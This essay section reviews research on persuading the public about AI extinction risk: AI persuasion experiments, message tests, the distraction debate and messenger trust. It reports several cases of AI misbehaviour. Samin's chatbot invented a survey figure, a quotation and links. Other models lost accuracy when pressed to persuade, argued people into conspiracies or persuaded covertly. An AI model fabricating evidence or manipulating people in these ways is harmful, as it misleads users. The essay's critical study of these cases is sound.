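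One speaker in *Why They Disagree* argued that people had learned from a century of robot fiction to see a takeover as the natural next step. If so, this fiction has made the conclusion easier to accept for reasons unrelated to the argument. Another speaker found military AI frightening but thought the comparison with nuclear weapons was invalid and fatalistic. Rethink Priorities' respondents had raised similar objections to the comparison.

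### What researchers have tested on other subjects

Nearly all the research on these two approaches concerns subjects other than AI risk, apart from some experiments with articles and videos about it. The most detailed research is on conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why, then had an AI model argue against it. Belief fell by an average of 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In other versions of the experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

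Telling the AI to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference to how far belief fell (11.6 points), and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate (11.9). When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, it used stories and emotional appeals, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. In a second experiment, the conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message tailored to what the person had written lowered it by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated topic lowered it by 1.4.

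These results favour explaining, but the AI always had each person's beliefs and reasons to work from, so the results don't show how well a standard explanation would have worked. The researchers could also detect only large differences. Conspiracy theories are unusually easy to answer with facts, because most make claims about past events. The extinction-risk argument is a prediction, so facts can support some of its steps but can't settle the conclusion.

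Politics may be a closer match, since people can know the same facts and still disagree. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. AI models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to use deep canvassing, a technique that relies on listening and exchanging stories, were less persuasive than models given only that basic instruction.

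Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some models a description of the person's views, and in some cases their age and politics, which added less than one point to the persuasive effect. Participants could raise objections during the conversation and the AI could answer them, so the small gain may not mean that asking people their views first is of little use. Being able to answer objections may also explain why conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

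Deep canvassing has a much better record when people do it. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, studied 230 canvassers who spoke to 6,869 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. The canvassers listened without judging and exchanged stories with the voters, and prejudice fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small but lasting effect. An AI model had a similar effect in *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, an experiment with 1,108 American adults. Attitudes changed most when the AI asked about a person's experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the AI told them a particular immigrant's story. Purely informational exchanges did not predict any change.

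Even in canvassing, what listeners hear seems to matter more than what they say. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) tested separately the kinds of storytelling that canvassers use, and found evidence that hearing about someone else's experience reduces prejudice. Kalla told The Assembly, a news site, that the most important story was the canvasser's own. He and Broockman had found no effect in their one experiment on abortion.

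Prejudice is an attitude towards people, so a story about one of those people is relevant evidence. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for extinction, which nobody has experienced. Researchers could describe how they came to be frightened, as Hinton and Coxon have done, but this gives listeners a reason to sympathise with them and much less reason to think they are right.

Motivational interviewing, which doctors and counsellors use, depends more on the listener. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) describes it as a collaborative style of counselling that helps people put their own reasons for change into words. A smoker usually has such reasons already, but a campaigner would first have to supply them to someone who has never thought about superintelligence.

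People can also accept an argument without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI models that focused on information about an issue were better than others at changing attitudes, but no better at getting people to act. Campaigners who want signatures may therefore need more than a good explanation.

### A chatbot that answers objections

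*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI models out-argued champion debaters and professional canvassers, so campaigners might reasonably have a model talk to people for them. In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, Mikhail Samin (2025) announced a chatbot that asks visitors why they don't expect AI to kill everyone, then tries to change their minds. He had been doing the same in person, with people ranging from Uber drivers to the staff of members of parliament. He listened for the information each person was missing and supplied it, which combines explaining the argument with starting from what listeners believe.

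A commenter suggested that the site borrow from motivational interviewing and show more interest in what visitors thought. Samin replied that it would be misleading to claim to care about their opinions. He preferred to be open about offering them information they lacked and would want.

The chatbot asks visitors to rate its replies on a scale that ends at "Completely changed my mind". Samin reported 24 ratings, with a median of 5 out of 10 and an average of 4.46. Twenty-four ratings would be too few even from a random sample, and these came from people who chose to give them, as he acknowledged. One of the zeros was from someone who already agreed with the chatbot. Nobody asked the visitors what they believed beforehand, so a 5 could mean a real change of mind or a polite response to an interesting reply.

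One visitor told the chatbot that humanity was probably playing Russian roulette with five chambers loaded, not six, and should stop. The chatbot kept arguing that all six were loaded. A human campaigner would probably have noticed that the visitor already agreed about what to do.

In the comments on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, another critic showed that the chatbot had invented a survey figure of 69% and a supporting quotation, and had linked to pages that did not exist. The critic called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin answered that this was an honest error, that the site warned people about bad links, and that the chatbot had said in the same conversation that most researchers did not expect doom. He is probably right that nobody intended the error, but a visitor who trusts the figure is still misinformed. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same weakness on a large scale.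 When they told one version of GPT-4o to use plenty of information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

### Courage and manipulation

Soares thinks that people who worry about AI spend too much effort guessing what listeners can bear. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written a few months before his book came out, he urges them to say what they really believe, and say it often. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a bigger worry, that superintelligence would wipe everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

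His other evidence is the reaction to early copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. He acknowledges that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The responses show that respectable people will publicly endorse a blunt book, but not how a more cautious book would have done. Hubinger's reply to Coxon in September 2026 is a better example of a blunt statement getting attention, though the attention doesn't show that people agreed with it.

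Soares also blames caution for the failure of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend of Soares who had helped draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He thinks politicians saw it as ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, and that a request for annual reports seems suspicious when it comes from people who believe everyone will die. He admits that he and his friend each saw what they had expected to see.

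He uses "courage" to refer to the content of a warning, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash. Yudkowsky once listed ten "obvious" reasons why AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A sympathetic reader with a doctorate in cognitive psychology admired the list until he noticed the word "obvious", which implied that anyone who disagreed was a fool. People who say what they believe will also give different warnings. MacAskill thinks that an AI takeover is far from certain, so he would be dishonest if he told people that everyone will die.

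Soares's advice is compatible with asking questions first. A campaigner can find out what Marian thinks and then tell her bluntly that AI could kill her grandchildren. The two conflict only when a campaigner uses the answers to change the message to what the listener wants to hear.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller spoke about AI at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staff. Miller began with extinction, but said that many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" about it, so he spent most of the talk on what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion if people survived. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, and described their makers as Bay Area atheists summoning a "sand-god".

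Miller thought the talk had gone well, judging by the questions and the interest from conservative media, but nobody measured whether it changed minds. Listeners may have concluded that the problem with superintelligence was its makers' politics, and that a conservative AI company could fix it. Miller tried to prevent this by saying that a superintelligence built in America would ruin America too.

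One reader was glad that Miller had given the talk but asked whether he really opposed atheism and genetic engineering. The reader thought that if he didn't, it was disrespectful and manipulative to talk as if he shared the audience's fears. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic, and that he had no objection to modest genetic selection. He did think that many people who want to transcend humanity had come to despise it. Much of the talk was sincere, since he is also a conservative and a father, as he told the audience. But his answer would have surprised listeners who heard him mock atheists.

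A commenter on *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* expected an AI to depose any dictator who used it, but thought that this was hard to explain. The commenter suggested persuading people instead that uncontrolled AI research leads to dictatorship, if they would then support the same policies. This is manipulation, even though the commenter may sincerely fear dictators, because the plan depends on listeners not knowing the main reason for the request. The plan could also fail, because people who have learned to fear dictators may be satisfied by an AI under democratic control, which would do nothing about the danger the commenter had in mind.

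Samin gave a different defence when someone asked whether his method would work just as well for false beliefs, such as the dangers of vaccines. He said the method depended on being right, because his chatbot relied on valid arguments. But he also kept its instructions private, for fear that others would adapt them to argue for anything. That fear is reasonable, given the results of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and AI models argued them into believing it. The researchers then had to arrange a second conversation to correct the false claims. A chatbot's success at changing minds, including about extinction, is therefore no evidence that its conclusion is true.

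Persuaders seem to lose little by being open about their aim. Costello and colleagues told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief still fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably less than usual. Hiding the aim may not help. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against people's views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. This had little effect on their views over eight weeks, but the subject seldom came up, and 40% of them never had a conversation that mentioned it.

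## Extinction compared with everyday harms as a message

Campaigners can talk about a harm that listeners already fear, and mention extinction later or not at all. For example, they could tell a grandmother about teenagers who confide in chatbots, or about office jobs that may not exist when her grandchildren leave school. Some people who worry about extinction now recommend this approach. However, it could lead to laws that don't reduce the risk of extinction, and listeners may feel tricked when they find out what the campaigner fears most. Critics who don't expect extinction also want less talk of it, because they think it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

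### A message test that ranked extinction last

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, directly compared messages about extinction with messages about everyday harms. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and they want the public to demand stronger rules on AI. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but doubt that such warnings work on most other people.

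A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 different random sets of four messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each set, so a typical message came up about three times per person. This technique, called *maximum difference scaling*, stops people from rating everything highly. A message that people pick as strongest and weakest equally often scores about zero.

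Of the six message themes, jobs scored highest, children did very well and weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk did worst in all demographic groups, but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Those aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, and Trump voters were unusually receptive to messages about weapons.

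A ranking can't show whether the lowest-ranked message had any effect. Suppose Marian finds all four messages alarming, the one about children most and the one about extinction least. She would pick extinction as the weakest even if that message alone would have persuaded her to sign.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One of the mental health messages, in which an AI therapist "made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that the theme would have averaged about zero without it. Trippenbach and colleagues think themes matter more than wording, because jobs and children beat the other themes however they were presented. But *UK Compass*, a British study of voters and AI, found that the strongest policy messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what to do about it, all of which a message about extinction could include.

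The message about jobs scored highest, but it may be less useful to campaigners than that score suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who chooses this message in a survey might therefore retrain rather than sign a petition.

### Other rankings

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, proposed experiments to measure what people are willing to do after reading about a particular harm from AI. Its proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, describes the group's randomised trial of 3,467 British adults that March. On an index of willingness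 to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index is probably relative, since its top score is exactly 100, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People more easily get angry about a data centre that raises their water bill than about a machine nobody has built. American voters also seem receptive to anger about work and wealth. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* was that AI works against "the working man" and installs "a rich and powerful elite".

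Social Change Lab, whose study ranked environmental harm first, receives funding from Climate Emergency Fund. But the lab registered its plans in advance, which limits how far researchers can adjust an analysis to suit a funder. Extinction came last in both the American and British studies, which used different methods. The results differ on what campaigners should say instead. Jobs did best in America, where Trippenbach and colleagues did not test the environment, but scored little more than half as much as the environment in Britain.

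Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 possible problems. They answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"), and their average answers put the problems in this order:

| Rank | Concern | Rank | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation | 9 | Plagiarism of human work |
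| 2 | Scams and manipulation | 10 | Bias and discrimination |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | 11 | Inequality |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | 12 | People using AI secretly |
| 5 | Concentration of power | 13 | Superintelligence |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | 14 | Low-quality AI content |
| 7 | Handing over more and more control to AI | 15 | Relationships with AI |
| 8 | Ideological bias | 16 | Suffering of AI systems |

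Superintelligence ranked 13th, but its average score was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). Many concerns ranked near each other have averages too close to separate. Handing over control to AI, which could gradually lead to the loss of control that proponents of the extinction argument fear, ranked six places higher than superintelligence. People may find handing over control easier to worry about because they can already see it happening.

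Half of the participants also read a longer description of each concern. The superintelligence description explained instrumental convergence, using the example of a machine told to make money. Across all 16 concerns, the average was 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of the superintelligence description alone may have been larger or smaller.

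Small differences in wording could explain some disagreements between studies. Relationships came 15th in Clearer Thinking's ranking, which described people's bonds with AI companions. Seismic's survey of about 10,000 adults in five countries also covered relationships between people, and 60% of respondents worried about AI disrupting relationships, compared with 57% who worried about jobs.

Neither American study had a separate category for privacy, although authoritarian control, which came third, includes surveillance. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of American voters in which 63% thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, while 56% thought it hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped. Privacy could therefore be a strong theme, but the poll didn't test whether talking about it makes people act.

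### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues draw on research about other subjects to give three reasons why the extinction message scored poorly. One is that people avoid thinking about death. According to *terror management theory*, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing worldview, so they may dismiss a message that everyone will die.

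People also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling. In an old story, a ruler promises one grain for the first square of a chessboard and doubles the amount for each square after that, and owes more than nine quintillion grains for the last square alone. Someone who makes the ruler's mistake may find it absurd that AI could go from helping with homework to running the economy within a few years.

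The remaining reason is that people respond better to information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested none of these explanations. Their survey shows that messages about extinction did worse than messages about everyday harms, but the reason may be simpler, such as respondents not believing the extinction messages.

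Some of the evidence from Trippenbach and colleagues counts against the explanation that extinction does poorly as a message because it brings death to mind. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they scored higher than extinction. The suicides of teenagers who had become attached to chatbots do too, and the researchers think these cases engage the public especially well. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news of a 16-year-old's death, while searches for "AI extinction" had stayed low for years, even around the 2023 statement.

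They also accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed public opinion. They reply that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and that many still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is a good answer, but it suggests that people can face the idea of mass death when they have something to compare it with. It therefore supports the explanation about personal experience and weakens the one about death.

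*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* also supports the explanation about personal experience. It describes a study in which stories about an identifiable victim raised concern, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling story was about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. Writers can therefore make a future danger vivid by describing an identifiable victim, though this is harder for extinction, which would kill eight billion people.

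If extinction scored low mainly because people have nothing to compare an AI takeover with, the low score could be temporary. The American test took place nine months before frightening examples involving AI systems began to appear.

### From present harms to future ones

Engagious, an American research company, ran focus groups in late July and again in August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In its dial tests, listeners turn a dial to show which sentences they like. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that appealed to all four groups.

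The script starts with problems people already have or can easily imagine: lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and threats to privacy. It then gives an example of an AI system that escaped its makers' control. Next, it covers future dangers, first from people who use AI to cause catastrophes or control others, then from AI that threatens humans by itself. It ends with specific laws, such as compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

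The July script tried to make catastrophe plausible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced these warnings with a real example, the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

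Focus groups are good for discovering why a sentence fails but bad for measuring how well a message works, because they involve few people, who react to one another as well as to the script. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and it changed other things between the two rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it admitted that the dangers sounded like Hollywood. Either change could have helped. Engagious also does not compare its order of topics with any other, so starting with the escaped AI might have worked just as well as starting with jobs.

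Engagious doesn't name its client either. It calls the script it recommends "pro-safety", and it also tested an "opposition script" about the benefits of AI, which it found full of weak arguments. Someone who wants regulation has an interest in that result, and a researcher who writes both scripts can easily give the other side a poor one. The Seismic Foundation has a similar interest, because it set out to find themes that would mobilise people. But campaigners who plan to spend money on a message also have good reason to want accurate results, and both organisations reported messages that failed.

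Campaigners already talk about AI's everyday harms in elections. Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for campaigns, connects AI with unemployment, energy bills and parents' worries about their children's future. This suits candidates because few voters rank AI itself among their top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

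Messages about extinction can also be about children. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes parents who had begun to ask whether AI could end humanity before their children grew up. Surveys that treat children and extinction as separate themes may leave out the most personal way of talking about extinction.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar warning from the British House of Lords. The Lords did not rule out a catastrophe, but they thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers.

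*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps and questions each one. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. The paper objects that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and that more investment need not stop anyone from dealing with present harms. In another version, technology executives use the subject to gain influence. The paper accepts that executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation, but questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent.

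If talk of extinction distracts individuals from harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, people who have just read about it should be less concerned about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants online, balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

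The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks, another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in subject. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

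The table shows the main effects of reading about existential risks. "Clear" means an effect remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | | +0.25, clear |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | | +0.12, not clear |
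| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36, not clear | +0.07, not clear |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42, not clear | +0.11, not clear |

The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Most of the other estimates are slight rises, which may mean that reading about extinction made people more suspicious of AI in general. Participants in the third study still thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

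This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about other harms. Months of headlines could have a different effect. The participants also didn't have to choose between dangers, since they could rate them all highly. Travis M. found that concerns about AI tend to rise together, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of his 16 items.

Parliaments and newspapers do have to choose between extinction and everyday harms, because they have limited time and space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but that the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention are an open question. Karl Bode's complaint was about what the press leaves out, so he could accept all of Hoes and Gilardi's results without changing his mind.

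### What the everyday message could cost

People who fear extinction have more reason to worry about the opposite distraction, in which everyday harms draw attention away from extinction. Suppose Marian joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots, and Parliament bans the chatbots for anyone under 16. She is satisfied and stops campaigning, while the companies continue building superintelligence.

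Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign could stall at parental controls, content warnings or symbolic bans, which would calm the public without giving governments much power over AI companies. Opponents could also dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic.

Some advocates of focusing on everyday harms hope that laws against those harms will also help prevent catastrophes. After a teenager's suicide, for example, a government might require companies to test AI systems before release, allow independent audits and protect whistleblowers. It could then apply the same rules to more dangerous systems. These advocates point out that separate campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became a lasting movement for "the environment".

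*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The act followed the death of Molly Russell, whose father spoke publicly about the harmful content Instagram had shown her. The government has since extended the act to AI chatbots, but the extension still concerns harm to people using online services, which is very different from controlling a superintelligence.

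California's 2025 AI laws don't show that concern about children can produce a law on catastrophic risks. The state passed one law on companion chatbots and another, SB 53, that makes AI companies publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but SB 53 dealt with those risks directly. The post describes the overlap between the two kinds of rules as its least proven claim.

How much the overlap matters depends on what a campaigner wants. William MacAskill, who favours many partial measures, could welcome audits and testing even if anger about chatbots had produced them. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, which would require much more. A halt could also eliminate jobs at companies and building sites that depend on AI, so a coalition formed to protect jobs might split over it.

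The Engagious focus groups provide some support for campaigning on everyday harms. In the first round, participants backed six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If the wider public feels the same, campaigners could win some useful laws without persuading people that extinction is possible. But agreeing with a policy in a focus group is easy, and AI companies can keep lobbying against a law long after its supporters have lost interest.

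Starting with everyday harms may also look insincere. Engagious planned to raise people's present concerns and then "harness that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks". A listener who discovered that plan might reasonably feel used. The plan would also strengthen the case of people who, like David Sacks, already suspect that the alarm about extinction is coordinated.

The problem is worst for campaigners who don't care much about the harms they describe. Garrison Lovely can talk about jobs and extinction without deceiving anyone, because he worries about both. Someone who thinks lost jobs are trivial compared with extinction could stay honest by saying that he worries a little about jobs and a great deal about extinction, but listeners might then ask why he began with jobs.

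Chatbots' harms to children connect more naturally to the argument about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests that parents who first worry about AI companions may come to understand why companies can't reliably make these systems safe. A chatbot that encourages a child to harm himself is a small example of the alignment problem, because its makers did not intend it to do that. A campaigner could use this example to explain why a much more capable system might be deadly. None of these studies tested whether people who hear about the chatbot go on to accept the argument about extinction.

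## Who delivers the warning and whether they are believed

Most people, including most journalists and politicians, can't check whether a superintelligence would resist its makers, so they judge the person who warns them. They can ask whether that person understands AI, stands to gain from being believed, or has lost anything by giving the warning, and whether other experts agree.

It is sensible to ask whether someone warning about AI knows the technology and whether they have money at stake. But the people who know the newest systems best usually work for the companies that build them, and so have a financial interest, while people without one often haven't seen the systems.

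### Executives, employees and everyone else

The heads of AI companies see new systems before the public does, but they have the most obvious reason to make those systems sound powerful. VandeHei and Allen point out that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Listeners ask why anyone would race to build something so dangerous, and the usual answer is that a rival would build it anyway, which may be true but is also convenient. Executives' warnings did not convince conservatives in the focus groups behind Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026).

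An employee who resigns has seen much the same systems as those who stay, but no longer earns a salary from the company. Coxon also gave up shares in Anthropic, which is good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs. Ball thought it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off a panic, and suggested that Coxon and Hubinger were "mere foot soldiers", although Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science.

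Fortune (2026) suggested that Coxon's "authoritative confidence" helped his warning spread. Confidence is a poor reason to believe someone, since people can easily be confident without knowing the subject. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously, so some of them were relying on her opinion of a researcher they had never heard of.

Academic scientists can combine expertise with independence. Hinton, for example, won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and, since leaving Google, has had no employer in the industry to protect. When he told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball complains, with some justification, that journalists assume the people who make a technology must know best. Hinton's prize shows that he understands how neural networks learn,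 but nobody has a record of correctly predicting what superintelligence will do. Scribner quotes the remark that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". The presenter could have asked Hinton how he reached his view.

A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 American adults found that supporters of different parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although AI itself was not a polarised issue.

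Campaigners such as Yudkowsky and Soares don't sell AI, but their organisations depend on donors who believe in the danger. Politicians can reach almost anyone, but their party's reputation affects whether they are believed, and Smith (2026) reported for NBC News that American voters trusted neither party to handle AI. Religious leaders can't vouch for the technical claims, but many of their listeners will trust their motives more than an executive's. They can also speak about whether a company may risk everyone's lives, a moral question on which engineers have no special authority.

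### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

Because every kind of messenger has some weakness, organisers try to get several kinds to sign the same statement. The best-known attempt is the *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. In only 22 words, it calls for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", and it names pandemics and nuclear war as dangers on a similar scale.

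Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre checked the signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Because both professors and the people building the systems had signed, critics found it harder to dismiss the warning as a sales pitch or an academic fantasy.

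DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. According to the preamble, people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the centre wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, but will find it easier to speak once he has seen Hinton's name and knows that his colleagues have seen it.

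This probably worked much better on researchers than on the public. More than three years later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a panic that began when "millions discovered" that leading researchers routinely discuss the risk of human extinction.

So many people could sign the statement partly because it gives no probability of extinction, no explanation of how it would happen and no policy. Someone who thought the risk was 1% could sign it alongside someone who thought it was 90%, and an executive could sign without promising to change anything. The signatures show that many experts thought the danger deserved attention, but Marian could easily take them for a prediction.

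Pollsters soon put the same statement to the public. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 American adults online on 2 and 3 June 2023 and adjusted the results to match the population. This survey was separate from the study that collected people's reasons for disagreeing. It estimated that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When it asked instead whether people supported or opposed the statement, 58% were in support and 22% were opposed. A YouGov poll of 1,001 voters that July, which Kestin and Soares cite, found that 70% agreed.

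Support was much lower among Harvard undergraduates. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that about 40% of the 273 students who passed a reading check agreed with the statement. Their age may explain part of the difference, since Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24. But Rethink Priorities still expected a majority of that age group to support the statement, so age cannot explain all of it. Students who had taken a class on AI agreed more often than the rest, so the lower support was not due to greater knowledge of AI. The classes may have persuaded them, or students who already took AI seriously may have chosen the classes.

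None of these surveys compared people who saw the signatories' names with people who didn't, so they can't show how much agreement came from trust in the signatories and how much from the appeal of preventing extinction. Rethink Priorities also warned that people who agree with the statement may not support any particular policy.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's statement goes much further, calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October.

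*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Barack Obama's national security adviser, five Nobel laureates, two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI and the musician will.i.am. The list includes no current head of a leading AI company. In a newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety and said there were over 50,000 of them. The Future of Life Institute later showed 134,015 signatures.

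The list is so varied that almost anyone can find a name they trust. A conservative churchgoer who distrusts actors and Democrats can look to the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". But the signatories' reasons also vary, so counting every name as support for the extinction-risk argument overstates that support. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and turn people into "slop junkies", which has little to do with extinction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

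The institute released a poll at the same time, in which 64% of American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was safe and controllable, or at all. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. But 16% were content with development at an ordinary commercial pace or faster, and another 16% held no clear position. The 64% was already a strong result, and exaggerating it gave sceptics a reason to distrust campaigners. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a later poll in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

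### Whom people say they trust

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll that asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust for guidance on AI safety. The research firm Bryson Gillette conducted the poll between 29 September and 5 October. AI researchers at universities came first, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. The report puts the share who chose researchers and international bodies at 69%, and says AI companies and their leaders scored significantly lower.

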